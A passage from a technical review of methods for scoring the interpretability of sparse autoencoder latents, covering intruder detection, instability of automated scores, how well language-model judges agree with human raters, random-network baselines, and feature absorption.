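A unit may get a low detection score because it has no clear pattern or because its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these possibilities by leaving out the description. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell active examples from inactive ones, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

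Paulo and Belrose's main test is intruder detection, adapted from a 2009 test in which people looked for the word that did not belong to a topic. Each trial has five extracts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. They highlight the active tokens in the first four and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting alone does not reveal the answer. The judge sees the extracts as a numbered list and names the intruder. A latent's score is the share of trials that the judge gets right, and guessing would give 20%.

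People averaged 64% on 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Most latents were therefore fairly easy to recognise from examples alone, but a substantial minority were not.

The simplest test is a direct rating. A rater reads the extracts that most activate a unit, with the active tokens highlighted, and judges whether they share a clear pattern or how coherent they are. Dunefsky and colleagues' blind comparison of transcoders and SAEs used this method, as did a human study of Gated SAEs, a later SAE design. The score is the share of units with a pattern, or the average rating.

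Language models can also do the rating. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used them to evaluate an SAE design that stores far fewer numbers in its decoder than an ordinary SAE does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of 25 latents from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. The ordinary SAE averaged 3.59, a moderately compressed one 3.72 and the most compressed one 2.83. The uncertainties were about 0.2, so the first two averages are indistinguishable. The two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, but the study had no human raters, so it did not test whether people would agree with either model.

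A rater does not have to predict anything, so a pattern they see in twenty extracts may be real or may be a plausible theme that fails on the next extract. Detection and intruder detection can expose such a mistake because these tasks have correct answers.

### How the choice of examples changes the result

Units usually look most interpretable at their strongest activations. Most of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic-script latent A/1/3450 are not in Arabic script, but someone who saw only its top examples would think it detected Arabic almost perfectly.

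Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects descriptions. They gave the language model that writes descriptions either a latent's top examples or a sample from its whole range of activations. They then scored each description on 100 inactive extracts and 100 active ones, with ten from each tenth of the range. Descriptions written from top examples were short and specific, and they were better at ruling out inactive text. But they missed more of the active text, and their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. Their average scores were lower on both detection and fuzzing. Some descriptions written from the whole range were too broad to be informative. Scoring only on the strongest examples would have hidden the weakness of descriptions written from top examples.

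Paulo and Belrose's test, which doesn't use descriptions, shows the same decline. People found the intruder in 78% of trials when the active extracts came from the highest part of the activation range, compared with 64% overall. Accuracy for the clearest latents stayed above 75% even at their weakest activations, so weak activity is not always noise. Accuracy fell more sharply for the less clear latents.

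Paulo and Belrose also checked whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. In this version, all five extracts activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. If the latent switched on for a single concept, the odd one out would be almost impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones in 51% of trials, well above the 20% expected from guessing. It did no better than chance when the four matching examples were weak. Many latents therefore seem to have strong activations that share a recognisable meaning and weak activations that are more mixed, and a score based on top examples describes only the strong ones.

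The choice of inactive examples also matters. For the "don't stop" latent, random text will rarely contain "stop", so the overly broad description will lead to few visible mistakes. Extracts with "stop" in other contexts would be a much harder test. Test items can also have more basic flaws, including the structural shortcuts discussed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026).

Even two random samples from the same text can give different results. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents repeatedly, each time changing one part of the procedure. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

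$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The "between" term is how much scores vary from one latent to another, and the "within" term is how much the same latent's score varies when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that the good latents stay good. Near 0, the differences between latents are mostly noise, and estimates can even fall slightly below zero. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

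| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Text corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples changed the ranking of the latents almost completely. On both tests, the ten best latents from one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best from another. Some of the effect of changing the corpus may be real, because a latent for programming code will behave differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain the effect of drawing new examples from the same corpus.

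The ICC also falls when latents are similar in quality, because there is then little variation between them to detect. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model and one layer of each network, so other set-ups may be more stable. Average scores were much steadier than individual ones. Their detection score measures how well the judge ranks active extracts above inactive ones, with 0.5 as chance, and its average on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

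Comparisons between decompositions usually depend on average scores, so the instability is less damaging than it looks in the table. But the differences between SAE designs were also small. In the simulation scores for Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. A small gap between two published averages could therefore come from the examples, and researchers should repeat the test with fresh draws before attributing the gap to the dictionaries.

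### Checking whether a unit responds to similar new text

A unit can have a clear pattern and still be inactive on much of the text that fits it. Suppose a latent is active only on text about harmful requests, but on just half of such text. All its active examples will fit the description "harmful requests". Random inactive extracts will rarely contain a harmful request, so detection will rarely reveal the cases the latent missed.

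Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such gaps with newly generated text. They collect 15 extracts that activate a latent, ten of them from its strongest activations, and prompt GPT-4.1-mini with these to write ten new texts with the same property. They then run the new texts through the original model and its SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of these texts that activate it. The prompt doesn't include a description of the latent. When they tried adding automatically generated descriptions, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

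Tian and colleagues applied this test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. Among 1,347 latents with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, however, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and autointerp score was only 0.24. Some sensitive latents also had low autointerp scores, which they attribute mainly to noise in the automated score.

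An obvious worry is that GPT-4.1-mini simply wrote unsuitable text. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare new samples with a latent's active examples, without telling them where each sample came from. The raters judged 102 samples, all for latents with high autointerp scores:

| Source of the sample | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the latent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the active examples, one sample "unrelated" |
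| Real text that activated the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| New text written for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The raters could spot text that did not belong, yet they found the failed samples almost as good a match as the real ones, so most of these failures were due to the latent. The raters could still have missed a subtle condition that the latent depends on. In that case, the latent would be responding consistently to something narrower than people noticed.

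One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for mathematics may be inactive on algebra if another latent covers algebra. The Arabic-script latent had a similar gap, as it was inactive on the prefix "al-".

The 82 insensitive latents are 6% of those with high autointerp scores, so the problem looks limited in this sample. But the sample excludes 79% of the latents that Tian and colleagues drew. They left out rare latents and those that did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples, and nobody knows how sensitive the excluded latents are.

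### How far language-model judges stand in for people

Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the standard and accept a language model's scores only if they closely follow people's. They did the human trials themselves, completing 10 to 20 for most latents, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 50 per latent. Over the 105 latents, the human and model scores had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, of 0.83, so people and the model largely agreed on which latents were easier. The people mostly scored higher than the model, which suggests that Claude was not relying on obscure patterns people cannot see.

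They also compared other automated scores with human accuracy at finding intruders, this time using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. For one of these scores, example embedding, a small network turns each extract into a vector, and the score is high if active extracts are more similar to one another than to inactive ones. This score does not use a large language model.

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
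|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Example embedding performed this well only after Paulo and Belrose trained the small network on latents that had scored well on fuzzing and detection. Without that training, example embedding's correlation was 0.42.

The low figure for detection matters because so many papers use it. In their earlier study, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how well 81 descriptions matched the text in 700 contexts. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. Fuzzing was ahead of detection in both comparisons. But van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores changed most with the wording of a description, so no single automated score is best at both matching human judgments and staying stable across wordings.

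The human evidence in the intruder comparison is fairly limited. The raters had designed the test, and people without their experience might perform differently. With 15 trials, chance alone will typically push the measured score of a latent whose true score is 64% about 12 percentage points too high or too low. Two people overlapped on only 40 latents, with three to five trials each. Their scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The choice of model also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder in just 27% of trials and its scores correlated at 0.52 with human scores.

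Jin and colleagues report agreement that looks much higher. They introduce a training penalty meant to stop an SAE from spreading one concept over several latents, and use GPT-5-mini to judge interpretability. To validate the judge, three annotators repeated its task for 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they studied examples that activated it, wrote their own description and predicted which of 15 new extracts would activate it, making 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. The correlation between an annotator's scores for the latents and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

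The two averages differ because one measures agreement on individual extracts and the other measures how the judges' scores correlate across latents. For example, two judges might each assess 30 latents, with 15 extracts for each latent. The first makes one mistake on each of six latents, and the second makes one mistake on each of six others. They give the same answer on 438 of the 450 extracts, which is also 97.3%. But the correlation between their scores is −0.25, because each judge gives a perfect score to every latent that the other marks down.

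Agreement on extracts can be high simply because most of them are easy, as when an extract has nothing to do with the description and everyone says "no". The differences between latents come from the few hard extracts. If nearly all latents score above 0.9, a single answer can move a latent from the top of the ranking to the middle. The actual correlation of 0.74 is far better than in the invented case, so GPT-5-mini's answers partly matched the annotators' on which latents were clear. With only 30 latents, though, a correlation of 0.74 for one annotator would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87.

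Agreement on averages may be enough for comparing whole dictionaries. When Jin and colleagues rescored five SAE designs with the larger model GPT-5, the ranking was the same as with GPT-5-mini. But under GPT-5-mini, only TopK was clearly behind, at 0.876, and the other four designs had averages between 0.912 and 0.924. When Jin and colleagues trained four of the five designs five times each, the uncertainty in the scores was between 0.005 and 0.012. The judges' agreement on the order of the top four is therefore weak evidence about which of them is more interpretable.

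Another small study found good agreement between an automated system and two human annotators. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a system that interprets latents through the text that activates them and their effect on the output. Over 40 latents, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of the two annotators, and it agreed with them on whether an interpretation passed in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. Two model judges, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with each other less often on a different set of 250 latents. They reached the same pass decision in 87.1% of cases on one score and 80.4% on another, so a judge validated against people on one sample cannot simply be swapped for another model.

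Agreement was much worse in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), which looked for latents that control personality traits such as extraversion. The judges were a language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and a panel of three psychologists. They read what the model being studied wrote when Zhang and colleagues turned a latent up or down, rather than text that activated the latent, and decided whether the answers were coherent and changed in the direction of the trait. Qwen and the psychologists each assessed 723 candidates. Qwen kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common.

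| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The model accepted 75% of the latents that the psychologists accepted, the figure Zhang and colleagues emphasise. But the psychologists had accepted only 36% of the latents that the model accepted, even though its instructions were to reject a latent when unsure. The model and the psychologists agreed on 70% of candidates, mostly because both rejected so many. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.31 for the counts in the table. Before the psychologists discussed their disagreements, a version of kappa for several raters averaged 0.74 among them.

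This result shows that good agreement on one task may not carry over to another. Models may still be good judges of ordinary latents, since recognising a personality trait in generated answers is harder than recognising round shapes in a sentence. In their final procedure, Zhang and colleagues had a psychologist check the model's labels and referred uncertain cases to all three.

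## High interpretability scores without a faithful decomposition

A latent can have a high interpretability score without representing anything the network has learned. Researchers have scored latents from networks with random weights and from SAEs with random parts, and the scores were often close to those from trained networks and fully trained SAEs. Other researchers have found that some scores depend heavily on how the test items are built or on the settings of the scoring procedure.

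### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. Three of these versions alter the token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

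| Version | Weights and embeddings |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random values with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | As above, but with the trained input and output embeddings |
| Step 0 | The model's own random weights from before training |
| Control | Trained weights, but every token gets fresh random noise as its embedding each time it occurs |

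Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then judged the descriptions, mostly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control.

The overlap was weaker in small models. The random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues mention work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suspect language is different because many concepts in text are tied to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight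 fork, need not be rare.

Their explanation starts from the text. Most tokens are rare, and each has its own fixed embedding, so the input to the first layer already has a sparse structure. A random layer need not destroy it. Suppose an activation vector is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ lists the strengths of many features and is mostly zeros, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

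$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The features now lie along new directions, the columns of $WD$, but the list $z$ has not changed. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find latents that are active on the same text as before.

Random layers may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random MLPs and found that SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were pure noise as when they had sparse features. They do not establish which of the two effects matters more in a transformer.

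For example, in the largest model, with all weights and embeddings re-randomised, one latent from layer 20 was most active on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic description, about people or entities with authority over something, was wrong, but a reader can see from the examples what activates the latent.

To find out whether such latents were typical, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero if all the activation falls on a single token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Latents in the random models also tended to score worse when they covered more tokens. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, such as one in layer 16 for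 numbers used as identifiers in addresses and formal documents. An average score does not show this difference, because a latent for one token counts as much as a latent for an abstract pattern.

The SAEs may still have described the random networks correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE could be faithful to that computation. The control supports this possibility, because the scores fell to chance once tokens no longer had consistent embeddings. The scores on random models must therefore have depended on something present in the activations. If so, the "Stark" latent is both interpretable and faithful, but its score does not show that the network had learned anything. The same caution applies to trained models, where a latent for a single token may also reflect little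 more than the input.

Autointerp scores can depend only weakly on faithfulness. Heap and colleagues trained deliberately limited SAEs on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token. These SAEs did clearly worse than the standard ones on explained variance and loss recovered, but had similar autointerp scores.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They built three baselines:

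- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is a random vector that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent are random and never change. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

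They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

To measure interpretability, they ran detection on 200 latents from each SAE, using GPT-4o-mini to write and test the descriptions. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90. The version with a soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.87 according to the paper's abstract and 0.88 according to its results section. One latent in the soft-frozen version was for words that express kindness and other positive traits.

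Two other tests check whether latents are useful. Sparse probing picks the latent whose activity best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text. It then measures how accurately a simple classifier can recognise the concept from that latent. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Causal editing tries to change one fact in the model's answers without changing related ones. For example, researchers replace some latent activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others.

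These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160 and averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

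Korznikov and colleagues highlight near ties between baselines and trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from different baselines, the frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every test. Across all their models and designs, trained SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With only three runs each, some of the other differences may also be real even though they did not reach significance.

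When a trained SAE and a particular restricted one score nearly the same on a test, a high score on that test is poor evidence that the trained SAE has found the network's features. For instance, among tens of thousands of latents, one is likely to correlate with a concept by chance, so a probing accuracy of 0.7 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The autointerp score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have encoders that are free to learn, so a near tie does not show that the trained SAE learned nothing, or that random latents are as interpretable as trained ones. The frozen encoder is the baseline whose activation patterns are close to random, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which is more than one might expect from random weights but far from a tie.

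The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any latent, if its direction is random. A latent does not have to match a feature exactly to be useful, however. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $u$ can be written as

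$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $u$. Training can choose $v$, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the learned part to 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68. The baseline therefore shows that an SAE can do well with directions that are mostly random, but the rest of each direction may be doing much of the work.

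Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their starting points, at least early in training. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most directions were still close to their random initial values at that point.

Some of the other near ties in causal editing are weak evidence. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail on the target fact and preserve all the others. The fully trained SAEs scored just 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and about 0.53 on Llama. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485. The test can barely separate good SAEs from bad ones at these layers. The tie at layer 12 of Gemma is better evidence, because the trained SAE scored 0.72 there.

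### Test items that give away the answer

A high score can also be weak evidence about the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026), Xupeng Chen examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. The sample covered 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

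Most items in these runs are 17-token extracts. Neuronpedia cuts the active extracts around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of cases, and that token usually has a mark. In the inactive extracts, the marks are in arbitrary places and rarely fall on the centre token. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and the text and answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

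The exact figure depends on which tokens had marks, which Neuronpedia does not store. Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's scoring code, but had to infer which version was in use. A wrong guess would affect the positions of the marks in inactive extracts. If those positions were completely random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. A second rule, which scored 0.969, avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks. Inactive extracts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

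The underlying problem is that the marks follow different patterns in active and inactive extracts. For any rule that uses only the marks,

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible gap between how often some pattern of marks occurs in active extracts and how often it occurs in inactive ones. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is 0 and no such rule can do better than 0.5. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software, by contrast, always puts a mark at one particular position in inactive extracts, and only 4.3% of active extracts have a mark there. A rule that says "yes" when that position is unmarked is right on 95.7% of the active extracts and all the inactive ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.98.

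Simulation has a similar weakness. In OpenAI's files for its neuron study, the five extracts that most activate each neuron come first. Predicting activity on every token of those five gives a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160 over the 400 neurons in Chen's sample. GPT-4 did not see the order of the extracts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

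The fuzzing judges rarely seem to have followed the centre mark either. In the runs for another 50 latents, each of three language models judged 16 items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The models accepted nine, nine and ten of the 11 active extracts with no mark at the centre, and all three rejected all five inactive extracts with a mark there. This small sample does not settle whether the models responded to the number of marks. Their accuracy on a latent was somewhat higher when the counting rule also did well on it (rank correlation of about 0.3).

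A judge trained on such data could learn the shortcuts. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's extracts to predict which tokens activate a latent. With descriptions, its predictions correlated at 0.526 with the activations of new latents. An identical network trained without descriptions reached 0.438.

Even if the judges ignore the shortcuts, the way the extracts are cut could distort comparisons between latents. To test this, Chen built new extracts for 49 latents, each 64 tokens long with the peak at a random position, and scored them with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 on the stored extracts to 0.331 on the new ones, although the two sets also differed in extract length and in the share of active text. The ranking of the latents changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the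 sets. The results did not meet the criterion for harm that Chen had fixed in advance.

The test for reordering was not very sensitive. Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed the centre rule with the scores on new extracts, and it detected a problem only when the centre rule had a weight of at least 0.6, so it could have missed a milder reordering. The experiment also used only one judge and one SAE.

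On the new extracts, swapping descriptions between latents cut Jev's correlation from 0.331 to 0.013, and the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Most of the 0.331 must therefore have come from the descriptions. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best description-free rule beside every published score. On the stored GPT-2 extracts, such a rule beats a balanced accuracy of 0.84, even though 0.84 is well above chance.

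### Settings that matter more than the dictionary

The choice of settings can also produce differences in interpretability between SAEs that have little to do with the SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the variance in scores due to four choices in the procedure with the variance due to the SAE design:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{corpus}} + \sigma^2_{\text{draw}} + \sigma^2_{\text{explainer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}} > \sigma^2_{\text{design}}$$

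The terms on the left stand for the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. The inequality held for all four scores tested, on both Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The design had its largest effect on detection in Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variance and the corpus for 50%. The fourth score, purity, measures whether a latent's strong activations are confined to the concept in its description. The draw of examples alone accounted for 67% of the variance in purity on one model and 62% on the other.

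This result could mean that the scores are too noisy to show real differences between designs, or that the designs produce about equally interpretable latents. Noise in the scores of individual latents largely averages out over a few hundred of them, so a large difference between designs should still be visible. The largest difference on Pythia-160M was in simulation, where the averages for Matryoshka and standard SAEs were 0.44 standard deviations apart. Even with only 100 latents from each SAE, that would be about three standard errors.

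But the same two SAEs differed by 0.01 standard deviations on fuzzing and 0.10 on purity, and in other comparisons one design did better on some scores and worse on others. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about which design is more interpretable by choosing a different score.

The ranking of latents by simulation score was unstable even between similar corpora. The Pile and C4 are both general collections, mostly of web text, yet the top ten latents on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than chance would predict. Readers could not have detected this instability from the descriptions, because their wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

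Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum standard for scores from repeated random draws: an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5, and at least twice as much overlap among the top latents as expected by chance. None of the four scores reached 0.5 across random draws on either model. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected the examples, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions. A score that meets the standard would be repeatable, but it can still fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

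### Checking latents against human annotations

Some measures do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the image representations of two models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used large image datasets that people had already labeled, so they needed no written descriptions or language-model judges. CUB describes birds in terms of 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO lists the objects in everyday scenes.

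Their first measure matches latents to labels. For each label, they look for the latent that is active on the most similar set of images, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of the latent's active images that have the label, and $R$ is the share of labelled images on which the latent is active. Suppose 50 images show a striped belly, and a latent is active on 40 of them and on 10 others. Both shares are 0.8, so F1 is 0.8. An SAE may split one concept across several latents, so a second version of the measure can combine up to three latents and count the group as active if any of them is active.

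A match of this kind is still only a correlation. A latent might respond to a background that often appears with striped birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for instance the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. For COCO they removed one kind of object and kept the rest of the scene. Their second measure, TAPAScore, is

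$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the latents matched to the attribute that appears, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change for the attribute that disappears. Activity counts as 1 or 0. If the right latents switch on and off, the first term is positive and the second negative, so the score is high.

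Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using CLIP. The matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse:

| Measure | What it tests | Could it identify the trained SAEs? |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other | No, it changed little |
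| FMS | Whether a classifier can predict labels from latents | On COCO but not on CUB |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same neighbours as in the original representation | No, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones |

Interpretability measures can therefore be sensitive to training, but this was an easier test than the ones earlier in this section. Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE on a trained image model, whereas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues trained most of each SAE. Nobody has shown that TAPAScore would also detect those cases. In a random network, a latent for a simple visual pattern might activate correctly on a striped belly, just as the "Stark" latent activates correctly on its token.

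Annotations also cover only the concepts that someone chose to label, so a latent for any other concept doesn't raise the score. An untrained SAE with more latents has better matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of the bird images, the corrected matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore, which uses the image pairs, peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Latents in the larger dictionaries fitted the labels better across the dataset but were less likely to respond when the attribute itself changed.

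## Changing a dictionary's sparsity, size and design

Mixed results like those of Klotz and colleagues are common when researchers change a dictionary's L0, size or design. Design here covers both the rule for activating latents and the training loss. The dictionaries in this section are all trained locally, to reproduce one layer's activations rather than the whole model's output.

### How L0 and dictionary size move the scores

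Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. Each SAE took eight tests, including loss recovered and an autointerp score similar to detection. These are the broad trends on Gemma-2-2B:

| Change | Loss recovered | Autointerp score | Feature absorption |
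|---|---|---|---|
| Lower L0 | Falls | Often rises | Gets worse |
| Larger dictionary | Rises | Rises | Gets worse for most designs |

On the first two scores, lowering L0 reduces faithfulness somewhat but improves interpretability, and enlarging the dictionary improves both. The absorption results in the last column complicate this, because absorption is a fault in the latents themselves that neither loss recovered nor the autointerp score reliably detects. Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best on every test and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

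### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. In an example from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation marks. Each narrow latent is easy to describe, and the reconstruction can be just as good. But no latent now represents punctuation in general, even if the network treats all punctuation marks alike. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a third of the latents in a dictionary twice as large represented anything new. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues seems less prone to splitting.

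In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but stops activating on some of the inputs that fit it. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because another latent had become specific to that name. The "Lily" latent's direction now has to include the general direction for female words too. The reconstruction is no worse, but anyone who uses the broad latent to find female names will miss "Lily".

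Sparsity causes this because every "Lily" is a female name, so activating separate latents for "Lily" and for female names would be redundant, and a single combined latent keeps fewer latents active. The gaps can be arbitrary, as in Karvonen and colleagues' example of a latent for words that start with S that is active on 95% of such words and inactive on the rest. To measure absorption, they train a classifier to recognise a token's first letter from the model's activations. They then look for tokens that the classifier gets right but the SAE's main latents for that letter miss, while some other latent supplies much of the same direction.

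The absorption measure can mislead if an SAE has other faults. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first released the benchmark, ordinary ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer designs. After the researchers improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the earlier figure was low because many latents in those SAEs were dead (never activated).

Sparsity can also merge distinct features that occur together. Bussmann and colleagues call this composition, and their example is a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

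### A two-feature example

A small calculation shows how a dictionary can reconstruct perfectly with the wrong latents. Suppose activations have two dimensions. Feature 1 is the direction (1, 0) and is always present. Feature 2 is the direction (0, 1) and joins it on half of the inputs. The activation vector is then (1, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half, and its mean squared length is

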